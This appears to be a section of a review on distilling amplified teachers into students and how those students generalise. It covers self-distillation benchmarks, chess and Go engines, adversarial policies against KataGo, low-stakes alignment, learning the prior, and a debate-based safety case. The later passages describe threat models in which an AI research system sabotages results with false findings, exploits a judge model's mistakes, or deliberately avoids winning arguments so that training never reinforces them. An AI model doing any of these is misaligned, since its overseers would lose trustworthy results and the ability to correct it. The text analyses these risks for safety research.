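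Stopping training early can also make a training method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that a student trained in thinking mode scored about four points higher when they applied the loss to more of each attempt. But they had stopped training the two versions at different times, and the difference after 25 steps of each was less than one point.

Another approach is to give the teacher less detail. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replaced each worked solution with a short hint naming a strategy, describing how to frame the problem, or giving its category. The full solutions averaged 657 tokens and the hints between 18 and 39. The table gives average scores on the AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25 competitions, using the best of eight checkpoints for each.

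| Teacher's context | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.93 | 60.28 | 62.13 |
| Full solution | 43.89 | 63.43 | 66.67 |
| Strategy | 40.83 | 64.07 | 68.24 |
| Framing | 42.78 | 64.81 | 66.85 |
| Category | 43.61 | 64.63 | 67.22 |
| Final answer only | 42.13 | 63.61 | 66.76 |

The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 in the 8-billion-parameter model, but no hint beat it in the smallest model. When Tian and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with three random seeds, the framing and category hints still beat the full solution on average in the two larger models, usually by about a point or less.

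The category hints did almost as well as the best hints, even though a student could often guess a problem's category by reading it. We would expect this from the averaging result if hidden details help little. But this study also paired a thinking teacher with a student that answered directly, and it included no teacher without context. Much of the gain in every row may therefore have come from thinking mode.

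Tian and colleagues also tested the students on broader shifts in wording and kind of task, using mathematics in seven languages, graduate-level science questions and two sets of logic puzzles. Showing the teacher the full solution gave the best result in two of the twelve comparisons (three model sizes on four tests), but no other context won consistently. Where another context won, it beat the full solution by 0.19 to 2.10 points. These margins are too small to support recommending one kind of hint for unfamiliar problems, because they come from single training runs and the winner was picked from five contexts.

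OASIS, a method from Hossain and colleagues, changes which attempts the teacher scores. The student makes eight attempts at each problem, and the teacher scores the shortest one with a correct final answer. The teacher's context is another attempt at the same problem, usually a failed one. The benchmark scores are again averages over AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25.

| Model | No training | Fine-tuning on written solutions | GRPO | OPSD | OASIS |
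|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.10 | 35.93 | 37.70 | 40.15 | 40.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.86 | 58.63 | 60.46 | 61.84 | 63.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.64 | 62.32 | 62.87 | 62.78 | 65.83 |

OASIS improved on OPSD by 3.05 points in the largest model. In the smallest, it improved by only 0.59 points, which Hossain and colleagues say could be due to chance, and it generated about 16 times as much text as OPSD. Hossain and colleagues present OPSD's shrinking gain as a limit on how well the method scales. However, Tian and colleagues found a gain of 4.5 points for full-solution OPSD in the same 8-billion-parameter model, with longer training and a more generous choice of checkpoints. In a longer run by Hossain and colleagues, OPSD reached 64.80, about a point behind OASIS. The shrinking gain is therefore partly due to the details of training.

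The best evidence of generalisation beyond the training distribution is for students whose teachers see reusable instructions. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate short logic problems into formulas that a program can solve. They compared a teacher that saw the correct formulas for each problem with one that saw the same brief instructions for every problem. These included using a single name for each concept, because the program treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated, and writing "for all x" explicitly in every general rule.

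The teacher in this study was a separate, larger model, so this is not self-distillation. Unlike most of the other studies, this one includes a baseline of distillation from the same teacher with no privileged context. The table shows changes from that baseline for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The score is the chance that four answers drawn from eight attempts at a problem are all correct.

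| Trained on | Tested on | Teacher saw correct formulas | Teacher saw an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA | ProverQA | +0.7 | +4.7 |
| ProverQA | ProofWriter | −8.7 | +7.9 |
| ProverQA | ProntoQA | −12.5 | −1.3 |
| ProofWriter | ProofWriter | +17.3 | +18.0 |
| ProofWriter | ProverQA | −10.0 | +6.4 |
| ProofWriter | ProntoQA | −1.0 | +5.9 |

The correct formulas helped on the dataset used for training and hurt on both of the others. The instruction helped in five of the six tests and did little harm in the sixth. Yu and colleagues had picked the instructions using earlier results with Qwen models, not to suit the Olmo student. Across both model families, scores were 4 to 17 points higher with instructions than with correct formulas in seven of eight out-of-distribution experiments. The exception was a Qwen student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, trained on ProverQA and tested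 on ProofWriter. The naming instruction lowered its score by 4.0 points, while correct formulas raised it by 2.8.

These instructions had the advantage that all three datasets use the same logical notation, so a rule about notation learned on one applies to the others. That may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The students faced new problems from different collections, but the kind of task was the same. An equally useful instruction for mathematics would have to apply to many problems, such as one to check a proposed count on a small case.

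This kind of instruction doesn't require a solution to every training problem, so a developer could use it on unsolved problems. Yu and colleagues needed correct formulas to identify some of the students' common mistakes, but once they had written the instructions, the teacher could score new attempts without correct formulas.

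## Students trained on the results of decomposition and search

A method of splitting questions might carry over to new datasets, as Yu and colleagues' general instructions did. But an IDA student learns only the final answers and has to answer unfamiliar questions in a single step.

### Splitting a question and answering it

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained two students on the outputs of a teacher, GPT-3.5. The teacher broke each question into at most three subquestions, answered those, and then answered the original question. One student learned to write the subquestions, and the other received the subquestions and learned to write the answers. Both started from Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

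The training questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or DROP, a set of questions about passages of text that often require counting or arithmetic. A typical DROP question asks how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half of a match. Both datasets include correct answers, which the researchers used to remove subquestions that had led GPT-3.5 to wrong answers and to give the answering student the right final answers. They then tested each student on both datasets.

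| Who splits the question | Who answers it | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Student trained on the same dataset | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 58.0 |
| Student trained on the other dataset | GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 51.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Student trained on the same dataset | 51.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Student trained on the other dataset | 11.3 | 8.0 |

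Wu, Bai and colleagues conclude that the ability to split questions generalises well, unlike the ability to answer them. The evidence on answering is strong, since the student trained to answer questions scored less than half of what the same model had scored before any training on the dataset it had not trained on.

Several results weaken the evidence that skill at splitting questions transfers to new datasets. On GSM8K, the student trained to split DROP questions scored only 0.2 points higher than untrained Vicuna. On DROP, the student trained on GSM8K closed less than half of the gap between untrained Vicuna and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also produced all the answers in these tests, and a strong answering model can partly make up for a poor split. In a separate test where GPT-4 produced the answers, untrained Vicuna's subquestions led to a slightly higher DROP score than GPT-3.5's (79.4 compared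 with 77.6).

Answering is harder for an IDA student than for Vicuna, because the IDA student isn't given subquestions. But when its teacher consists of copies of its predecessor, the IDA student should already know the facts its teacher knows, whereas a small student like Vicuna may not know facts that a much larger teacher knows. Such a gap matters for answering "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?", which requires two birth dates, but not for splitting it into subquestions, which only requires reading it.

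Learning to split questions also made Vicuna worse at answering them. Its GSM8K score as an answerer fell from 28.4 to 6.0. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model to predict the overseer's decisions and another to answer questions.

### Keeping the answer and dropping the steps

System 2 distillation is closer to IDA, because the same model is both teacher and student and the student answers without help. Its name comes from psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. Researchers tested it in 2024 on Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta:

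1. The model answers unlabelled questions using a method with several steps.
2. It does this several times, or with changes that should not affect the answer, and the researchers keep only consistent answers.
3. They discard the steps and train the model to give the surviving answers directly.

One task was to join the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rewrote the question in more detail. After training on filtered answers from the second method, it got 98.0% right without rewriting the question. A student trained on the model's direct answers, filtered in the same way, got 69.5%. Much of the improvement came from training on filtered answers, and the better teacher added another 28.5 points. On a second task, tracking whether a coin was heads or tails, the student got 75.7%, slightly below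 its teacher's 77.2%.

Both tests used questions like those in training, but a third task included an out-of-distribution test. The model had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Its slow method was to list criteria, score both answers on each, and combine the scores. The training pairs came from a collection called Open Assistant, and the researchers kept a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. They then tested the students on MT-bench, a separate collection for which human experts had chosen the better answers. These figures are simple averages over MT-bench's eight categories, which include writing, mathematics and coding.

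| Judge | Agreement with human experts |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 58.4% |
| Student trained on the model's direct verdicts | 60.7% |
| Teacher, using the slow method | 66.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's scores and verdicts | 69.3% |
| Student trained on the teacher's verdicts alone | 72.2% |

This is one of the few out-of-distribution comparisons between students taught by the same model with and without amplification. Amplifying the teacher raised the student's score by 11.5 points, and the student did best when it learned only the verdict. It beat its teacher, probably because the filter had removed verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. The distribution shift was mild, however, since both collections contain ordinary chatbot requests.

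The method failed on GSM8K, where the student did badly on test problems from the same dataset. The model had labelled 7,461 problems by reasoning through each one ten times and taking the most common answer, which was right 56.8% of the time. The wrong labels probably don't fully explain the failure, because in the last-letter task the student reached 87.5% even without the filter, although its teacher was right less than half the time. It seems more likely that the student could not do several dependent calculations before writing its first token.

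*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) gives a related reason why some problems need search at the time of use: language models write from left to right and do not go back, so they can fail when an early choice decides everything that follows. The limit seems to lie somewhere beyond a single step, since the students of Shin and colleagues (2026) learned to answer questions of up to four parts without splitting them.

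### From passages to whole books

A summary of a novel depends on far more text than GPT-3 could read at once. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, therefore kept the decomposition instead of having a model summarise a whole book in one step. Their program cut a book into passages, and a model based on GPT-3 summarised each one. The same model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries.

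Early in the project, the researchers trained the model only to summarise the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and combine those summaries into one. They then had it summarise 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen in training. This required it to summarise later passages and combine summaries of summaries, but people rated its summaries about as highly as those of a model trained on every level. On BookSum, an existing set of books with reference summaries, its summaries shared slightly more words with the references than the other model's did, scoring 43.2 compared with 41.5.

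This is partly because the researchers found training on the higher levels difficult, and one of their later models was noticeably worse than its predecessor. The tasks are also very similar at every level. The model always reads a few pages of text and shortens them, so a longer book mostly means more steps of the same kind. Zhang and Parkes's slow addition generalised to longer sums for much the same reason.

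In this work, only the amplified system summarised books successfully, because nobody trained a student to do it in one step. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues mention distillation as a possibility, but the student would have needed to read the whole book at once. Distillation would also have saved little computation, since the first summaries take up most of it.

The model's own training produced some unfamiliar inputs. Whenever the model improved at summarising passages, the summaries it later had to combine changed too, and no longer matched those it had trained on. The researchers call this auto-induced distributional shift. They did not measure it systematically, but found that more training on summarising passages generally improved the combined summaries as well, so the benefit of better inputs outweighed any harm from their unfamiliarity.

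Mistakes still built up as the model combined summaries of passages into a summary of the whole book, and people rated the whole-book summaries much lower than the individual steps. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average they were well below human ones. Splitting the book into passages caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A student trained on such summaries would learn to make the same mistake, even if it could read the whole chapter.

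### Expert iteration

Board games show more clearly what distillation loses, because researchers can run the same network with and without search. In expert iteration, search improves the network's choice of moves and the network learns from the result. AlphaZero and KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, both work roughly like this:

1. For any position, a neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
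2. The program searches from the current position. At each step, called a visit, it follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, gets the network's estimate there, and uses it to update its view of the earlier moves. Moves that turn out well get more visits.
3. The program plays games against itself, usually choosing moves with many visits.
4. The network trains to predict the share of visits each move received and the winner of each game.
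5. The new network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

In a simple form, the loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's prediction of z, π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. In an invented position, the network gives 0.70 to a capture, 0.25 to a defensive move and 0.05 to a third move. The search finds that the capture loses material, and after 100 visits the three moves have received 15, 80 and 5 visits. The second part of the loss is 1.31 at first and falls to 0.61 if the network learns to match these visit shares. The next search then starts from better move probabilities, so its 100 visits can find something new.

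The network does not learn everything the search finds. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between chess programs, some of which used only their networks' move probabilities.

| Program | Network alone (Elo) | With 400 steps of search (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |

Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available game points. AlphaZero's network alone would therefore score about 2% against AlphaZero with search, and Leela's network alone about 4% against Leela with search. Choosing moves by the networks' estimates of who was winning narrowed the gaps, but both networks remained more than 400 Elo points below the versions with search.

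Ruoss and colleagues also trained students by standard distillation. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a search-based engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. Their largest student, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations. It reached a rating of 2299 in the tournament and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, while Stockfish reached 2711 and solved 99.8%.

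The student played about as well as Leela's network did when it chose moves by probability, even though the student learned from a fixed teacher in one round, whereas Leela's network had improved along with its teacher. This is the nearest available comparison between standard distillation and a method like IDA. But the two networks differed in design, training games and the information they received, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from such comparisons. The tournament also used ordinary chess, so we can't tell from it which kind of student would do better on unfamiliar positions.

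A network can retain some long-range judgement without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognised a fortress (a defensive position that the opponent cannot break through) and found the only move that saved the game. This was a single position, chosen as an illustration. The leading engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from a list of computer players, which uses a different scale from the tournament.

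### Chess positions unlike those in training

Chess960 games start with the back-row pieces in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. A smaller student from Ruoss and colleagues, with 9 million parameters, had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled the training data more carefully. They trained a 270-million-parameter student on Stockfish's best moves after removing every position that can arise only after a pawn is promoted to another piece. The training data therefore contained no positions in which a player had three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They also let the student choose illegal moves.

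| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of the familiar kind | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Games with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The student clearly learned how the pieces move in a way that applies to boards it has never seen. It is harder to tell how well it chooses between legal moves. A puzzle normally has one good move, so failing to match Stockfish is usually a mistake. At the start of a game, many moves are about equally good, so the 22.7% in the table may reflect Stockfish's arbitrary choices among them as much as the student's weakness. The study gives no comparable figure for the ordinary starting position.

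Whole games give better evidence. Mészáros and colleagues had the student play against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, which still search but make deliberate errors. In ordinary chess, the student was rated 115 points above the third-lowest level. In Chess960, it was rated 124 points below that level, so its expected score against it fell from about 66% to 33%.

On the website Lichess, where it played people and other programs, the same student had almost equal ratings in the two games, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so their play weakens as much as the student's when the starting position changes. Stockfish works out its moves in the same way from any starting position. If this explanation is right, the teacher's search generalised to Chess960, but the student's compressed version of it did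 so only partly.

The student did even worse at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black against a version of Stockfish that supports Horde's rules. It captured pieces sensibly as Black, but it finished last in the tournament.

The student did not use search in any of these tests. Stockfish's results in Chess960 show that search can cope with the new positions when Stockfish's evaluations guide it, but not how well it would do if it relied on the student's judgement of positions the student had never seen. Researchers have tested that kind of search in Go, using positions that an adversary chose.

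### KataGo's mistakes, with and without search

KataGo plays far better than any human. Its network without search is about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to find ways to beat it, and it succeeded.

The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search.

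The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by leaving a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, where any human player would see that they could not avoid capture. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules used, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so it lost.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary. This one built a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounded with a ring. The adversary gradually surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to defend it before the adversary could capture the whole ring.

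| Attack | KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | None | 99.9% |
| Passing trick | 8 visits | 15% |
| Ring | None | 100% |
| Ring | 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| Ring | 10 million visits | 72% |

KataGo's network had learned from search in every round of training, and the tests added search again on the same kind of unusual position. Against the passing trick, a tiny search prevented most losses, probably because KataGo only had to look two moves ahead, to its own pass and the adversary's reply, to reach the end of the game and a loss. However, the adversary's win rate against KataGo with 8 visits rose from 15% to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly instead of only its network.

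Search helped much less against the ring attack. KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many as 4,096. More visits reach more positions, but KataGo evaluates each one with the same network, which wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. Unless the search reaches the capture itself, the extra visits mostly repeat the mistake.

Amateurs could beat the adversaries at Go. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several other strong Go programs. These programs were still good at Go in general, but none had learned to handle one kind of position, which seldom arose when they played against themselves.

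### More training and a different network

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-written ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and two defences of their own.

For the first of these, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

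For the second, they used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network and trained it from scratch on its own games. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, the new network played at about the level of the best humans.

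| Defence | Attack | Search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
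| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same new adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 visits | 78% |

Training worked well against attacks that KataGo had already seen. The network trained on hand-written positions never lost to the original ring adversary. In the alternating scheme, each new version of KataGo soon beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time with 256 visits. But slightly different attacks beat KataGo again. Almost every successful adversary still used a ring, but changed its size, its shape or the stones inside it. Human players hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the versions in the same way.

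The gift attack was the exception. The adversary led KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from taking stones back. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The strongest evidence for adding search comes from the new adversary in the nine-round test. Eight times as many visits cut its win rate from 81% to 4%, so KataGo's network must have judged these positions well enough for a longer search to find the right defence. Search helped less against the last adversary in the original series, which used another version of the ring and still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. A developer could not have predicted this difference from KataGo's play in ordinary games.

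The vision transformer's defeats suggest that the convolutional network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did. A program that plays only against itself may never need to build or attack a ring, so neither the search nor the network learns to evaluate one. They could not rule out a weakness of neural networks in general, because every program they tested had been trained in the same way. Attacking a Go network trained by standard distillation from a teacher without this weakness would help distinguish the two explanations.

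Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, but finding the attacks is difficult. In their nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

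## Labelling new inputs instead of relying on generalisation

A developer who doubts a student's answers to unfamiliar inputs can collect some of those inputs, have the amplified teacher answer them, and train the student on the teacher's answers. With enough of these answers, the IDA student in the invented addition example might improve from 50% on 40-digit sums to nearly its teacher's 90%. The improvement would not be evidence that the student generalises better, because 40-digit sums would now be inside its training distribution.

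### Retraining on the inputs that arrive

Once the student is in use, the developer can repeat this indefinitely:

1. The student answers requests as they come in.
2. The developer draws a random sample of recent requests, and the amplified teacher answers them.
3. The student trains on these answers along with the older data.
4. The updated student takes over, and the process starts again.

The teacher costs several times as much to run as the student, so it can usually label only a fraction of the requests. Suppose it labels 1% of them, and one request in 1,000 is now of a new kind. On average, the teacher labels its first example of the new kind after 100,000 requests, when the student has already answered about 100 of that kind. The developer could have the teacher label the requests on which the student has the lowest confidence, but this would miss those that the student gets wrong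 with high confidence.

Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, works out when such delays are tolerable. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from an earlier one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant times

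ρk√T

Christiano values each decision on the assumption that the system behaves well from then on. The total loss then splits into one term per decision, which is the value of the right output minus the value of the output the system gave. If the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum), then by a standard theorem the total loss of a model that keeps learning from its latest errors grows only like √T. Neural network losses are not convex, so the argument is heuristic for them. Christiano expects a similar limit when the right behaviour is about as easy to learn as the wrong behaviour.

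In an invented example, a wrong decision costs at most £100, the delay is 50 decisions and the hidden constant is 1. The limit is £500,000 over 10,000 decisions, or £50 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is £5 million, or £5 per decision. But if one wrong decision could cost £10 million, the limit over a million decisions would be £500 billion, which is too high to be useful. Retraining afterwards would not recover the money lost.

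The limit also assumes that every label is right and that retraining never stops. Once a developer stops training a student, the student can do arbitrarily badly when its inputs change. Low-stakes situations can also still be harmful. Christiano describes a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, yet things go badly wrong because people cannot tell what any of the steps is for.

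### Learning the prior

Sometimes the labeller is no better prepared for the new inputs than the student is. In 2020, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way to teach people what the old data shows before they label the new data. Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, using photographs of dogs.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* starts from Christiano's objection to fitting a network directly to data, which is that the choice between explanations that fit equally well depends on details of how the network trains. Suppose one set of dog photographs, D, is labelled by breed and a second set, D′, is unlabelled. The people labelling D′ know dogs but not breeds. Every husky in D is standing on snow, while some of those in D′ are on grass. A network could fit the labels in D equally well by recognising a fluffy, wolf-like dog or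 by counting white pixels in the lower half of the picture, but people would immediately reject the second explanation.

The scheme uses that preference by searching for a text z, here a set of instructions for recognising breeds, that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The prior is how plausible people find the instructions before they see any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to label y for photograph x if they took the instructions as true, and the sum covers every labelled photograph in D. Nobody has to study the whole of D, because each judgement concerns one photograph. The full procedure is as follows:

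1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and how plausible various labels are given a text. Two models learn to predict these judgements.
2. A search uses the two models to find a text with a high total.
3. As the search moves to new texts, people judge those too, and the models train on the new judgements.
4. People use the final text to label a sample of photographs from D′, and a model trains on those labels.

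The finished model only has to handle photographs from the source it trained on, because people, with the help of z, do the generalising from snow to grass.

In an invented version of the example, D has 20 photographs. With the description of a wolf-like dog, people give the right label a probability of 0.90 for each photograph, because other breeds also look like wolves. With the snow rule, they give it 0.99. They think the description has a 1 in 100 chance of being the right instruction and the snow rule has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

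| Text | Log prior | Fit to 20 photographs | Total | Is a dog like this on grass a husky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | −4.6 | −2.1 | −6.7 | Probably |
| "Any dog standing on snow" | −11.5 | −0.2 | −11.7 | Almost certainly not |

The description scores higher here, but each further photograph of the same kind favours the snow rule by about 0.095. The gap between the priors is 6.9, so the snow rule scores higher once D has 73 photographs. The scheme therefore needs a description that fits the data nearly as well as the shortcut does, so z must contain most of what a network could learn from D.

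Christiano thinks that the text z might need to be many orders of magnitude larger than the model that uses it, too long for anyone to read or even write down in full. He suggests that another model could produce any part of it on request, breaking broad statements into simpler ones until a person can read them. An amplified model, or two models debating, would find the passages relevant to a question and show them to the person. The scheme therefore requires amplification. If the amplified model misses the passage on huskies, the labels for D′ will be wrong.

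Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes points out that it is easier to teach someone to recognise a dog breed by showing examples than by describing it, and that nobody knows how to write instructions for predicting how a protein folds. She considers making z a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then run the network and check whether the notes made sense. If a supposed husky detector fired whenever a snow detector did, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they would give that z a low prior. This would require them to understand the network well enough to notice such problems.

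The search is also difficult because text does not provide the smooth gradient that ordinary training follows. One idea is to train a model to imitate people proposing and revising hypotheses. Another problem is that people are bad at judging how likely a long list of claims is to be true together, since the claims can interact. Without amplification, the answers would be worse than those of a person who had spent years working with D. Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

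### Rare inputs with catastrophic results

Labelling a fair sample of the new inputs, even perfectly, controls only the student's average quality. Suppose a student trains on N questions, then answers 10N more from the same source, and has a 1 in 10N chance of giving a disastrous answer to any question. There is about a 90% chance that it gives no disastrous answer to the N training questions, and about a 63% chance that it gives at least one in use.

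In 2018, Christiano distinguished two ways for a system to fail on a rare input. In a benign failure, the system cannot handle the input and behaves erratically. In a malign failure, it still acts competently but towards the wrong goal. He thought eliminating benign failures completely was neither possible nor necessary, and he proposed three ways to address malign ones.

The first is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause disasters and the developer trains the model on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a test case in which one model suggested continuations of a text and a classifier blocked any that involved an injury. People used a tool to look for injuries that the classifier missed.

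A model can still have failures after an adversary has searched and found none. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A day's search would then find 16 failures and a year's search only 24, while a system in wide use would encounter many more. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to new versions of the same attack after nine rounds of adversarial training. Christiano therefore suggests making the adversary's job easier, for example by letting it set some of the model's internal activations directly instead of finding an input that produces them. The adversary's control must be limited, because with too much it could make any model fail.

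The adversary also needs a definition of failure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, a standard low enough for a model to meet on every input, yet sufficient for safety if the model also does well on average.

Verification, the second method, means looking for a proof that no input leads to a disaster. Such proofs are very hard to find for large networks, and they require a precise definition of a disaster. Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as that definition. If a developer trusts a model of H, the overseer who splits the questions, and has verified the current student, she also has a trusted model of the amplified teacher. She could then verify the next student against that model, and repeat the process each round. One objection is that a proof about every input may need far more consultations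 of the slow model than training does. Christiano replied that the number might be modest if the property being verified is easy to satisfy, so that many models near the trained one also satisfy it.

The third is interpretability, which means examining a network's internal workings. Christiano is optimistic about it because training only makes a model competent at things it does during training. A malign failure needs competence, so it must rely on machinery that also runs on ordinary training inputs, where a developer could look for it. However, if she trains the model on every fault she can recognise, the only faults left may be ones she can't. Christiano would treat finding even one such fault as a near miss and a reason to rework the project.

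All three methods depend on an overseer who can recognise a disastrous answer from a student that may be more capable than any person. Christiano hoped that amplification would produce such an overseer.

### Debate as a source of labels

An overseer or teacher that is itself a trained model can have weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if it trains directly on the helper's signal. IDA may allow a developer to steer training away from inputs that could fool the helper. Rewarding a student whenever a judge approves its answers creates an incentive to find the judge's mistakes, while training it to imitate a teacher's answers creates little incentive to find the teacher's.

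Debate accepts that risk and uses a reward meant to favour honesty. Two copies of a model argue about a question, and a person or a model of a person decides who won. The debate follows a single line of argument down to a point small enough to judge, whereas full amplification would examine every branch. In the version described in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), one copy breaks its conclusion into subclaims and the other gives each subclaim a probability.

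A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The use here is research inside an AI company. One copy of the system advises the company's researchers and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection for about 12 hours, returns something like a research paper, and is then reset. The main danger is sabotage, such as false results. The argument rests on four claims:

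- Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can.
- A system that debates that well gives wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases, ε′.
- In use, the error rate does not rise above a slightly higher level, ε.
- The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

Continued training supports the third claim. Debate scores every answer and action, including those during use, and the system trains on the scores every k steps. Buhl and colleagues adapt Christiano's limit to labels that are sometimes wrong, which gives ρk√T + ρε′T. In the example with £100 decisions, an ε′ of 1% adds £1 to the loss per decision. Christiano's term falls to £5 per decision after a million decisions and keeps falling, but the extra £1 remains however long training continues.

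For the fourth claim, they assume the worst about every remaining error. If sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, the developer must show that one session is very unlikely to contain that many. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 10. If errors were independent, about one session in nine million would contain ten or more. But a system that took no bad actions in 99 sessions and 100 in the next would have the same average error rate. The average alone guarantees only that at most one session in ten has ten or more bad actions, so the case also needs evidence about how errors cluster. Checks during a session might catch a sudden run of errors, and a trained checker debates the final paper several times, but the same systematic mistake could get past both.

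The first two claims have gaps as well. A model could avoid trying arguments that would win, so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Debate has made judges more accurate in experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not in experiments where the debaters had little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

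In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail because the first serious error may come before any retraining. One partial remedy is to run the debate on actions the system is considering before it takes them. Another is to find ways to draw out bad behaviour during training, using data that closely resemble real use.

### Relying on easy or weak labels

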